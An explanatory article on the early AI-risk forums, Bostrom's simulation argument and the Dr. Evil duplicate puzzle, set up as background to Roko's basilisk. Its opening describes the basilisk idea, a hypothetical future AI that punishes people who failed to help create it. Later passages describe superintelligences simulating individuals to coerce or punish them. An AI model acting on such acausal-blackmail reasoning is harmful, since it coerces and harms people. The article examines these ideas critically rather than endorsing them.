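# Roko's basilisk, simulated copies and acausal reasoning in early discussions of AI risk

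## The forums, the people and the ideas they shared

Roko's basilisk is the idea that a future AI, otherwise benevolent, would punish the people who foresaw it and did too little to bring it about. A user called Roko posted the idea on the blog LessWrong in July 2010. The blog's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject. Few people had read the original, but far more then heard the story.

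Roko's post came out of a conversation that had been going since the 1990s on a handful of mailing lists and blogs. Participants expected someone to eventually build a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Much of their writing was about how to build such a machine or how to survive it. Some also asked whether it could run a copy of a living person, whether the copy would know it was a copy, and whether an AI that did not exist yet could influence people who merely predicted it.

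### From the Extropians to SL4

The oldest of these forums belonged to the Extropians, who were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. According to a cover story in The Observer (1995), Max More, an Oxford graduate, went to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity and developed the Extropian ideas there with Tom Morrow. The two founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, while their following grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement. The Institute published a newsletter, held conferences and hosted an email list. Members had their own handshake, and several changed their names.

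The writer Jules Evans, quoted in Roughly Daily, puts the email list at about 100 people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky. The printed magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*, which also calls the email list hugely active. But the list had slow periods. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson, 1994) relays the list's own count for one in early summer, 24 messages from 21 people.

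Subscribers did not have to accept a creed. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) told newcomers that the principles described attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees".

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a separate, narrower mailing list for "Singularitarians", who hoped to reach the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of minds greater than human ones) as fast as possible. He wrote that the Extropians list had drawn repeated complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He would vet every applicant to the new list, and he ruled out debate on ethics and on whether a given future was desirable in principle. Under the charter, a member who wanted to claim that "Singularitarians" held some view could first call a vote to make sure that at least 80 per cent agreed. Yudkowsky added that his own idea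 of the list was only one opinion.

The SL4 mailing list followed, and its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking technologies, especially artificial general intelligence. Moderators kept discussion on topic, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. The split was probably not very bitter, since the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first live chat.

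### The Institute and the blogs

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence dates from July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded it, describes its work as computer science and mathematics research to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Safety became its purpose later. A commenter under Roko's *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), a LessWrong post about the personal cost of giving, recalled that Yudkowsky founded the Institute when he thought the world needed a big concerted effort to build a general AI, before he worked out why an AI's values mattered. The 1999 charter's emphasis on speed fits that account.

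Ten years on, the Institute was still tiny. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed its staff in early 2011 and recorded spending of around $500,000 a year (Karnofsky, 2011). Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. The Institute had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the Institute's tax filings (the title is the Institute's initials), shows that it also depended on a few large donors in 2007, when three gave $323,000 between them. The Institute did not have enough in the bank to cover a year's costs.

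Meanwhile the conversation had moved to blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality, in November 2006. An early snapshot in Rice's timeline lists 21 contributors, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who later worked at the Institute. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from there to start LessWrong, and posting opened to ordinary users in March. Some of the first users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. Many of the same people had followed one another from forum to forum for a decade or more, and wrote in a shorthand newcomers found hard to read.

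On LessWrong, anyone with a few points of "karma", which other readers awarded by voting, could publish a post without an editor's approval. A post therefore represented only its writer's views, even though the Institute had helped to found the site and, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Roko was an intern at the Institute when he wrote his. Readers showed afterwards whether they agreed, by voting and commenting. The thread under *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* gives a fair idea of the range of reactions. One commenter wrote "Invalid logic", and in a long quarrel one regular told Yudkowsky that he had no idea why anyone needed the Institute. Another commenter mentioned that a related article, most likely the basilisk post of the following day, had stood at minus eight votes before it disappeared.

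RationalWiki, which is hostile to the community, grants that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, but says that they advocate almost all of the premises. There is some truth to this about Yudkowsky, but it overgeneralizes about LessWrong, whose users disagreed about the premises too.

### What a reader of these forums took for granted

"Friendly AI" was the Institute's name for a superintelligence that reliably preserves human values. As RationalWiki explains, such an AI need not be obedient, or kind to any particular person. An AI counts as "unfriendly" if its builders cannot show that it will preserve human values, even if it hates no one. It might, for example, wipe out humanity as a side effect of doing something else.

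This leaves open which values, and whose. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which held that the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Programmers would build a machine that works out how people's current wishes would change under those conditions and acts where the improved wishes agree, rather than write out a moral code themselves. Yudkowsky described CEV as obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, but people were still discussing it as the plan for Friendly AI in 2010. One commenter under *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* described the Institute's approach in similar terms, as inferring the utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that human decisions imply, idealising it by reflection, and then building a self-improving AI around the result. He thought mainstream institutions could easily come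 to adopt this approach. CEV matters to Roko's argument because the AI in that argument is the one the Institute hoped to build.

Participants also tended to think of a mind as a pattern of information that runs on a brain and could, in principle, run on a computer. In these discussions, a simulation means a computation detailed enough to contain conscious people, if this view of minds is right. Bostrom argued in 2003 that we may be living in one. Some Extropians in the 1990s also held that a simulated copy of you is you, which is a separate and more contested claim.

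Expected value is a standard way of comparing gambles. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a donor can make one of two gifts. The first is certain to save one life, so its expected value is 1. The second has one chance in a million of preventing seven billion deaths, so its expected value is 7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 7,000 lives. By this measure the donor should choose the second gift, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. But nobody knows how to measure that probability, and if the true chance is one in ten billion, the second gift is worth only 0.7 of a life and the donor should choose the first.

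According to RationalWiki, the Institute itself once claimed to save eight lives for every dollar it received. Yet when Karnofsky said he rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify the project, the Institute's representatives agreed with him. They said that others might make that argument on the Institute's behalf, but that the Institute did not. The two positions are consistent only if the Institute thought its chances were much better than infinitesimal.

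### The donor's burden

To someone who accepted a calculation like the one above, every other use of money or time began to look like a loss. The Institute's small size made this worse, because one person's gift could visibly change what it could do. *SIAI* is a mild case, written by a reader who worried about existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from a catastrophe) and felt an obligation to do more. The reader went through eight years of tax filings, decided to give more than an earlier pledge, and then had only to find an amount that would not cause "wife aggro".

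Roko's *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, of 22 July 2010, discusses the same problem without the joke. He argues that markets pay people for being useful to strangers, while charity has nothing comparable. He then applies public choice theory, the economics of political decisions, which explains why a small group with a lot at stake often beats a large group whose members each have little at stake. A serious donor takes money and effort away from a few people close by, who notice and retaliate, while the billions who benefit each gain a tiny amount and ignore the donor. As a result, friends find the donor weird, potential partners keep their distance, and the donor loses status.

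His evidence was mostly personal. He described worsening relations with his family and pressure from friends. He wrote that believing the world is in grave danger, and that only a select group understands this, "makes you feel like you are in a cult". He also mentioned an important, unnamed person in the movement whose partner had pressed for less involvement for the sake of the relationship. He cited some psychological studies on status and romantic motives too, but said each was only a small amount of evidence.

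This post is very weak evidence about donors in general. It is better evidence of how Roko felt the day before he posted the basilisk, under a title that offered "solutions" to the same burden. RationalWiki exaggerates the earlier post, claiming that Roko wrote about Institute donors whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The post contains no such case. It describes one relationship, which is strained over participation, and Roko does not say that money was involved.

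Several commenters thought Roko had misidentified the cause of the problem. One argued that people close to you resent anything that takes your attention, whether or not it is charity. Another suspected that the trouble lay with futurist causes in particular, and that someone who gave to a tuberculosis charity would have no such problems. A third recommended the religious tithe, a tenth of income, as enough to matter without making the giver noticeably poorer. In his reply, Roko emphasised attention more than money. If people working on existential risk could and would limit it to 5 per cent of their spare mental energy, he wrote, there would be no problem, either for him or for the others he had in mind.

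Many people in or near these circles took the ideas seriously but felt no such duty. GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but declined to call the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. The following February, Karnofsky still accepted many of the Institute's most controversial views but doubted that it had the right team. Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory others held up as a model of Friendly AI research, replied under Roko's post that he did not work on Friendly AI but on philosophical questions that interested him, some of which happened to be relevant.

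### The main texts, by date

RationalWiki supplies the dates of Armstrong's and Roko's posts and of the end of the ban.

- Early 1990s: Hans Moravec, *Pigs in Cyberspace*
- 2003: Nick Bostrom, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*
- 2004: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*
- 2007: Rolf Nelson's messages to SL4 on deterring a rogue AI
- February 2010: Stuart Armstrong, *The AI in a Box Boxes You*
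- March 2010: a further post by Armstrong, on "acausal blackmail" (a threat that works only because its target predicts it)
- 2010: Yudkowsky, *Timeless Decision Theory*
- 22 July 2010: Roko, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*
- 23 July 2010: Roko, *Solutions to the Altruist's Burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, the basilisk post
- July 2014: David Auerbach's article on the basilisk in *Slate*
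- October 2015: LessWrong lifts its ban and publishes a wiki page on the basilisk

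## The argument that we may be living in a simulation

The Extropians had read a rough version of Bostrom's argument ten years before he published it. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined a far future in which machines have turned most of the matter within their reach into computers. He estimated that a human brain would fit into 10¹⁵ bits, and a person with a body and immediate surroundings into 10¹⁸. If every hundred atoms held one bit, the matter of a single solar system could store 10³⁰ cities of a million people each.

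Moravec expected the minds in these computers to care about human affairs roughly as much as humans care about those of bacteria. But just as people sometimes think about a particular bacterium under a microscope, a vast mind might occasionally recall a human event, in such detail that the person remembered would be alive inside the memory. These minds would have so much capacity that even an infinitesimal share of their attention would be enough to replay all of human history many times, with variations. Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost certainly one of these replays, that it probably never happened physically, and that nobody inside could tell.

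Moravec published the essay in the magazine *Extropy* in March 1993. The replay idea takes up only its last paragraph. Moravec did not estimate the share of computing capacity that would go to replays, and an infinitesimal share of an enormous capacity could produce almost any number of them, including none. He also did not explain why a person should reason as if they could be any of the people in the replays. Bostrom tried to fill both gaps.

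### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom circulated a draft in 2001 and published the paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. It concerns ancestor simulations, in which a civilization simulates its own past, or variations on it, with conscious people inside. A "posthuman" civilization is one with technology advanced enough to run such simulations.

The argument relies on the view that a mind could run on a computer, which is common on these forums and which philosophers call substrate independence. It also assumes a lot of computing power. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene conservatively estimates that one computer could simulate the whole history of humankind a million times every second.

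If both assumptions hold, Bostrom argued, at least one of three things is true:

1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it becomes posthuman.
2. Posthuman civilizations hardly ever run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The published paper puts the reasoning into a fraction:

f = fP·fI·N / (fP·fI·N + 1)

Here f is the share of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations. fP is the share of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, fI is the share of posthuman civilizations that are willing and able to run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number that each of those civilizations runs. The 1 in the denominator is the original history that each civilization lives through, so there are on average fP·fI·N simulated histories for each original one.

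Suppose that one civilization in a hundred survives, one in ten survivors is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a million. The product is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one input at a time.

| fP | fI | N | Simulated histories per original | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
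| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The result depends mostly on N, the average number of simulations run by each interested civilization. The formula treats N the same way as fP, the fraction of civilizations that survive, and fI, the fraction of survivors interested in running simulations, but neither fraction can exceed 1, while N has no obvious ceiling. If N is a million, survival and interest can both be rare and f, the fraction of observers who are simulated, will still be close to 1. For f to fall to a half, fP times fI would have to be one in a million. This is why Bostrom's first two alternatives are so extreme. They require nearly all civilizations, not just most, to die out or lose interest.

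The formula also assumes that every history contains the same number of people. If the civilizations that go on to run simulations had much smaller early populations than the rest, f would be lower. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki's 2011 correction to the argument, noted by Thomas (2023), addresses this gap.

To get from f to a belief about yourself, you need one more premise, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If a share f of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence (your subjective probability) that you live in a simulation should be f. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about which person in the world you are. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, defends the principle by imagining that everyone guesses whether they are simulated. If f is 0.999 and everyone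 guesses that they are not, 999 people in every thousand are wrong.

None of this shows that we live in a simulation, because either of the other alternatives may be true. Bostrom was targeting a combination of beliefs common on the mailing lists. In the draft abstract of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) called it a "transhumanist dogma" that there is a significant chance we will become posthumans who run ancestor simulations. He argued that this is false unless we are already in a simulation. The published abstract uses "belief" instead of "dogma".

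Estimates of the third alternative's probability vary widely. Greene reports that Bostrom recommended dividing one's confidence among the three, which gives about one third. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a later figure from Bostrom of about 20 per cent, and in the FAQ Bostrom says only that the probability is "substantial". Among other philosophers, David Chalmers puts it at 25 per cent or more, and Schwitzgebel at between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

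### Simulating history and simulating you

Roko's basilisk and some related fears involve a superintelligence that simulates particular people in order to influence, test or punish them. Bostrom's argument is far from showing that this happens. Even if f were 0.999, every simulator could be a historian who never interferes with anyone. The fears also require that the simulator takes an interest in a given individual, knows enough to re-create that individual, and gains something by treating the re-creation in a certain way, and Bostrom's formula has no term for any of these assumptions.

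The second of these additions is hard to meet. In *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Carlsmith (2022) points out that even a careful ancestor simulation would consist mostly of people who never existed, because so little evidence about real individuals survives. Moravec also thought that most replays would be inventions. This is a serious problem for an AI that wants to punish a specific person who lived decades before it, though not for a historian studying what causes wars.

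Bostrom discusses simulations centred on particular people, in which a simulator could save computing power by giving full, conscious detail to a few individuals and filling in the rest of the population with simpler programs. He suggests that simulators would pick the people they found most interesting, so someone like Elon Musk might have an extra reason to suspect a simulation, though he calls this kind of reasoning murky. Carlsmith doubts that the extra reason adds much. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. If there are even a hundred complete simulations of our history, the janitor should already be about 99 per cent confident of living in one, and any number of additional Trump simulations could raise Trump's confidence by only about one more percentage point. The argument applies to famous people, so it has little bearing on an obscure reader of a mailing list.

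Others have proposed that a simulator might be studying the arrival of superintelligence. Robert Bradbury, whom Hanson (2001) quoted in a message to the Extropians list, suggested that someone might run simulations to see how often civilizations "crash and burn" at the Singularity. In *Our Reality*, a 2025 LessWrong post, James Miller and a user called avturchin suppose that we live in a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a powerful AI with a goal unrelated to human welfare. As it expands through space, it wants to know what other superintelligences it may meet, so it simulates many species up to the point where they build one. To save resources, it fakes most of the cosmos and of human history, and perhaps many of the people. The idea is closer to the later fears because this simulator is a superintelligence with a purpose. But it wants to know what a whole species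 builds, regardless of which individuals helped, so it has no reason to reward or punish them.

### Objections

The philosopher Brian Weatherson attacked the indifference principle soon after Bostrom's paper came out. One way to resist the principle is to deny that people inside and outside simulations have the same evidence. On this view, someone who sees a real hand has the hand itself as evidence, while a simulated person has only an experience that feels the same. *Simulation expectation* (Thomas, 2021) examines how far simulation arguments depend on the opposite view, that evidence consists only of what is available from the inside. Bostrom replied to Weatherson that he was not raising a general doubt about the external world. He starts by trusting our ordinary picture of it and argues that this picture, including what it implies about future computers, gives us a specific reason to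 revise it.

Bostrom's guessing test has some force here, because the simulated people can say the same thing about real hands, and they will all be wrong. But this will not persuade someone who thinks that real hands provide better evidence, because on that view the people with real hands were entitled to their answer.

Carlsmith raises a different difficulty. Suppose humanity goes on to run billions of ancestor simulations, but no record survives of the exact books on your shelf, so nobody in those simulations sees your shelf. You do see it, so you are not one of the simulated people, however many there are. Carlsmith considers this a poor way to prove that you are not in a simulation, but he thinks it shows that the simulation argument cannot rest only on the claim that you might be one of the simulated people in our own future.

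His repair starts from what you should have expected before you saw anything. In a world with one original history and nine simulated ones, nothing about a particular bookshelf makes it more likely to turn up in the original than in any of the simulations. So if you later see that bookshelf, and you think the world is of this kind, you should assign a probability of no more than 10 per cent to being in the original history.

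The repaired argument may be too powerful. Suppose all the evidence showed that simulations require an impossible amount of computing power and that an asteroid was about to kill everyone. A civilization with vast computers might still have simulated an enormous number of worlds in which people find that same evidence. Unless this possibility starts out less likely by an equally enormous factor, you should still conclude that you are in a simulation, and it is then hard to see why Bostrom's evidence about computers mattered. One can block this conclusion by refusing, as Bostrom does, to compare worlds that contain different numbers of people, but Carlsmith remains wary of the argument.

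The assumption about consciousness is easier to assess. If a computer cannot have experiences, then no simulated person is conscious, and anyone who is conscious can rule out being one. Greene argues that simulated people who behaved just like us would need almost the same computations as a human mind, so we should expect them to be conscious. This argument only works for someone who already thinks that the right computation is enough for experience. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is enough should put their chance of living inside such a computation at no more than about 50 per cent. But there may be other ways to produce an artificial life. Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, argues that we should take simulated lives seriously even if computers cannot sustain consciousness. One example would be a biological brain that receives all its experiences from a machine,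 which Moravec described in 1992.

In 2020 the astronomer David Kipping analyzed the problem with Bayesian methods, assigning starting probabilities to rival hypotheses and combining them. He merged Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody runs ancestor simulations, and gave it the same starting probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. We can be in a simulation only if somebody runs them, and in that case we probably are, although a few people must still live in the original history. The probability that we are simulated therefore stays just below one half, no matter how many simulations there are. With the figures in the first row of the table, it is 0.5 × 0.999, or 0.4995.

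Bostrom's even split among three alternatives gives a lower probability that we live in a simulation than Kipping's estimate does, although some people take Kipping's result as a refutation of Bostrom. The result depends mostly on the starting probabilities, and neither man has strong evidence for his.

Kipping also found that if humans began running such simulations, the odds that we live in one would rise sharply. Bostrom agrees, since we would then know that the first two alternatives were unlikely. Thomas denies that running simulations must raise the odds, but he argues on other grounds that we are probably simulated. If you live in the original history and there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity will run a billion simulations, there will be, on average, ten million simulated histories for each original one. Thomas thinks expected ratios like this make it much more likely that we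 are simulated. Carlsmith objects that someone who has accepted the simulation argument has no reason to keep the 1 per cent estimate. They could conclude instead that if they live in the original history, humanity will almost certainly never run the simulations.

Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. What we know about computing comes from observing this world, and if this world is a simulation, the one outside may have different physics. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the original argument applies. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives holds. This seems right as a defence of that claim, but as Carlsmith points out, it cannot help anyone conclude that they live in a simulation, because in the second case they don't, by assumption.

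The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that the energy and computation a simulation would need make it nearly impossible that we live in one. Bostrom answers that a simulator does not need to compute every atom. It can leave out whatever nobody is looking at, invent details when somebody runs an experiment, and edit the memories of anyone who notices a mistake. These shortcuts would reduce the energy and computation needed, but they also mean that physical experiments could hardly count against the hypothesis. Bostrom accepts that the useful evidence is mostly indirect. For instance, if we learned that nearly all civilizations destroy themselves, the simulation hypothesis would become less likely.

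### How to live in one

After reading Bostrom's draft, Hanson (2001) wrote *How To Live In A Simulation*, about how a person should act given that they might be living in one. He announced the essay on the Extropians list in March 2001. He used expected value to argue that even a small chance of living in a simulation should affect your choices, provided your acts have different consequences there.

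Hanson looked at why people make simulations now and guessed that most future ones would probably be entertainment. He described a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, which a future guest visits for one night. The simulation covers the building and little else. If the guest gets bored, it may end, and if the guest goes for a walk, the program may delete the partygoers to make room for people in the street. A simulated partygoer who wanted to survive should keep the guest amused and indoors, and would have no reason to save for retirement or send money to Ethiopia, because neither would exist.

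He generalized from cases like this, advising readers to care less about other people and the distant future, live more for today, try to take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy. This was nearly the opposite of what the Singularity Institute's donors believed, since the distant future was their main reason to give. Hanson also considered descendants who like to "play a moral God", rewarding and punishing simulated people for how they lived. In that case, he wrote, you might do well to live a life they would praise. He did not know what they would praise, but he doubted that they would put much emphasis on humility.

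Hal Finney, replying on the list the same day, called the essay "a bit 'iffy'" and counted 21 "if"s in it (Finney 2001). His main complaint was that these speculations depend heavily on what the simulators want. This is a good objection, because a simulator who is a party guest wants drama and one who is a historian wants people to behave normally, so advice that suits one could ruin the simulation for the other. Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound as far as they go, but are weak and partly cancelled by other considerations. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to people and animals. He makes an exception for superintelligence, where he thinks the possibility of a simulation may matter to how people build it and to what it decides to do.

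### Shutdown

The simulators might also switch the simulation off. In another reply to Hanson on the list, Bostrom (2001) wrote that they would probably often do so once a simulation took a lot of computing power to run, as it would when its inhabitants became posthuman. On this view, we should hope for the second alternative, in which posthuman civilizations survive but don't run ancestor simulations. The following year he included shutdown in a list of existential risks, which Greene reads as ranking it the third most probable cause of human extinction.

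Greene explained the mechanism in more detail. Every computation inside a simulation uses capacity on the computer running it. If the people in an ancestor simulation start running their own, and the people in those do the same, the demand could grow without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a runaway program. A simulator could instead alter the simulation, for example by making its inhabitants lose interest in computers, but that would spoil it for anyone who wanted to study how history really works. A civilization about to switch on its first ancestor simulation also has strong evidence that it is in one itself, and therefore that going ahead risks termination.

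One of Greene's examples is Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program to run millions of variations on her own past. To stop the simulations from running further simulations, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use it. When Margaret decides whether to start the program, her choice changes her evidence about who she is. Deciding to start it makes it likely that she is one of the simulated Margarets, who are about to die because of that decision, while deciding against it makes this less likely.

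In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington proposed ways to test whether our universe is a simulation. Bostrom describes one that looks for irregularities in the arrival of high-energy cosmic rays. Greene worries that if such a test succeeded, our history would diverge from the original, the simulation would lose its value for research, and the simulators might end it. Bostrom agrees that it would be better not to run a test that could settle the question, but he doubts that anyone can design one, since the simulators could fake the result.

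This depends on the simulators' motives as much as Hanson's advice does. Greene's argument applies to simulations run for research. He argues only that we are at least as likely to be in one of those as in one made for entertainment, and that the researchers might choose to end it.

Merely thinking about simulations looks much safer. Hanson suggested in 2001 that if many people in the original history believed they were in a simulation, having too few believers in the copy could be a problem. In a message, Hanson (2001) quoted the philosopher Mark Walker's reply that this again depended on the experimenters. If they wanted subjects who suspected nothing, Walker argued, we ought to act as if we were not in a simulation. The blogger Scott Alexander sides with Hanson in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019). He argues that every civilization probably goes through a stage of wondering about this,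 so simulators who panicked each time it happened could never simulate a realistic one. Bostrom makes the same point about his own argument, which both original and simulated civilizations would come up with.

Carlsmith's advice on how to act is tentative, and he says he has not thought about the question much. He would be sorry if simulation arguments made someone less altruistic or less stable. He suggests that even someone who thinks they are fairly likely to be simulated has reason to act as they would want a person in the original history to act, because they might be that person, with a real future to protect.

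## Being unable to tell whether one is the original or a copy

If someone threatens to torture an exact copy of you, you may be frightened because you care what happens to the copy or because you suspect that you are the copy. Retellings of these stories often merge these two fears, which rest on different premises.

You can fear for your copies while being quite sure that you are the original, but only if you have a reason to care about them. The fear that you are a copy yourself requires only uncertainty about which you are, so even a completely selfish person can have it. Bostrom's simulation argument already raises this uncertainty in a general form. In the cases below, someone copies a particular person to make that person do something.

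### A person as a pattern

Many people on the Extropians list, and later on LessWrong, thought of a person as a pattern, much as a novel is a pattern of words. If you burn one printed copy of a novel, the novel survives in the others. On this view, an exact copy of you is you just as much as your current body is.

Lee Corbin (2001) defended a strong form of the view on the Extropians list. In one of his examples, one duplicate of you goes to Honolulu and another to Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. He thought you would be both, and rejected the idea that you might turn out to be the one in Honolulu, with only "a zombie (or something)" in Spitsbergen.

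Corbin, who wrote that he had argued about identity for over thirty years, sorted people into seven positions. The most sceptical would travel by space warp but would not let a machine take their atoms apart, even if it reliably put them back together. The next group would allow this if the machine rebuilt them from the same atoms at the other end. People in the sixth position expected to become one duplicate in particular, whichever survived and resembled them most. Corbin called this "closest continuer" theory nearly incoherent, because it seemed to need hidden machinery that carried the soul into one duplicate and not into the others. People in the seventh position expected, at least intellectually, to have all the experiences of all their duplicates.

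Others on the list found the seventh position no easier to understand. J. Goard (2001) asked whether you would expect to experience being each duplicate at the same time if the duplicates never merged their memories. Harvey Newstrom, quoted in Corbin's reply, wrote that duplicates would have no more connection to each other than twins do. He added that if parts of one person need not communicate or even know about each other, we might as well call everybody in the universe one cosmic mind. Corbin replied that he meant only sufficiently similar duplicates. The argument was still going in October 2002, when Corbin answered a member who had called being in two places at once "sheer and utter nonsense".

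Theories of psychological continuity are the closest philosophical theories to the pattern view, but they make a more limited claim. *Identity and the Copying of Minds* (Pruss, 2006) describes them as holding that you would survive if someone copied your memories and personality into another brain, destroyed your own brain, and made no other copies. In a threat against copies, the original is still alive, so someone could accept such a theory and still deny that the copy is you.

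The pattern view strongly supports the first fear. If the copy is you, its pain is yours, even if you are certain that you are outside the computer. On the opposing view, the copy is someone else, and you have only the concern you would have for any stranger who might suffer because of you.

But the second fear, that you may be the copy, remains if the original and the copy are two different people, and it arguably fits that view better. There is then a fact about which one you are, and you may not know it, whereas Corbin would say you are both. So saying "the copy isn't me" answers only the first fear.

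### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), describes a case that relies on the second fear alone. Dr. Evil, in an impregnable base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Evil's at every moment, and Dup is reading the same letter. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone.

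Nobody can reach Evil, and he does not care about duplicates. Before the letter came, he might have planned to ignore any threat of this kind because only the duplicate would suffer. Elga argues that this plan fails once the letter arrives, because its reader cannot tell whether he is Evil or Dup. His memory of growing up as a young evil mastermind doesn't help, since both of them have it.

Elga explains why memory is no help with the example of O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. This gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, because at 2:00 he would not remember one either.

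Elga then states a general principle of indifference. He defines a predicament as the situation of a particular person at a particular time in a possible world. If two predicaments belong to the same world and are subjectively indistinguishable, down to the apparent memories, they deserve equal credence. Without the restriction to one world, you would have to take the idea that you are a brain in a vat in some quite different world as seriously as your ordinary life, which Elga calls absurd. He thinks you may dismiss the idea that your whole picture of the world is false, but if that picture includes a duplicate in your exact state, you may not assume that you are the original.

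This still leaves the question of why the split should be exactly even. Elga's argument concerns Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. The person who wakes could be in any of four situations: heads and Al (HA), heads and the duplicate (HD), tails and Al (TA), or tails and the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have on waking:

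1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, so HA + HD = 0.1.
2. It should stay at 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al, so HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1.
3. It should also stay there if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, so HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1.

The second and third claims imply that TA and TD are equal. Tails has a total probability of 0.9, so each is 0.45. Putting 0.45 into the second equation gives HA = 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45, or one half.

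The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with a case in which the coin determines who wakes up. On heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and on tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake up in this state of mind however it landed.

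If this is right, Evil should think it as likely that he is Dup as that he is Evil, and he should surrender. Elga is not entirely comfortable with this, because the fate of the Earth might then depend on a "brain race". Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Evil with millions.

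### Weatherson's reply

Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), thinks that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots on a fair wheel the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to put a precise number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that whether you are Evil or Dup is more like the second case. You can treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of exactly one half.

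This affects what Al learns when he wakes in the coma case. Weatherson compares him with Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a fair die to choose a horse in a six-horse race. At first, Jane's credence that the die landed on 2 is one in six. Then she hears that Mack has won, so the die landed on 2 if and only if the second horse won. Since she has no idea how good that horse is, her belief about the die becomes equally vague. Similarly, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, and his 10 per cent credence in heads may turn into a range.

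Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) dispute the same step. Using a Bayesian analysis, they argue that Elga's treatment of the coma case is circular, because one of his assertions is justified only for someone who already accepts indifference.

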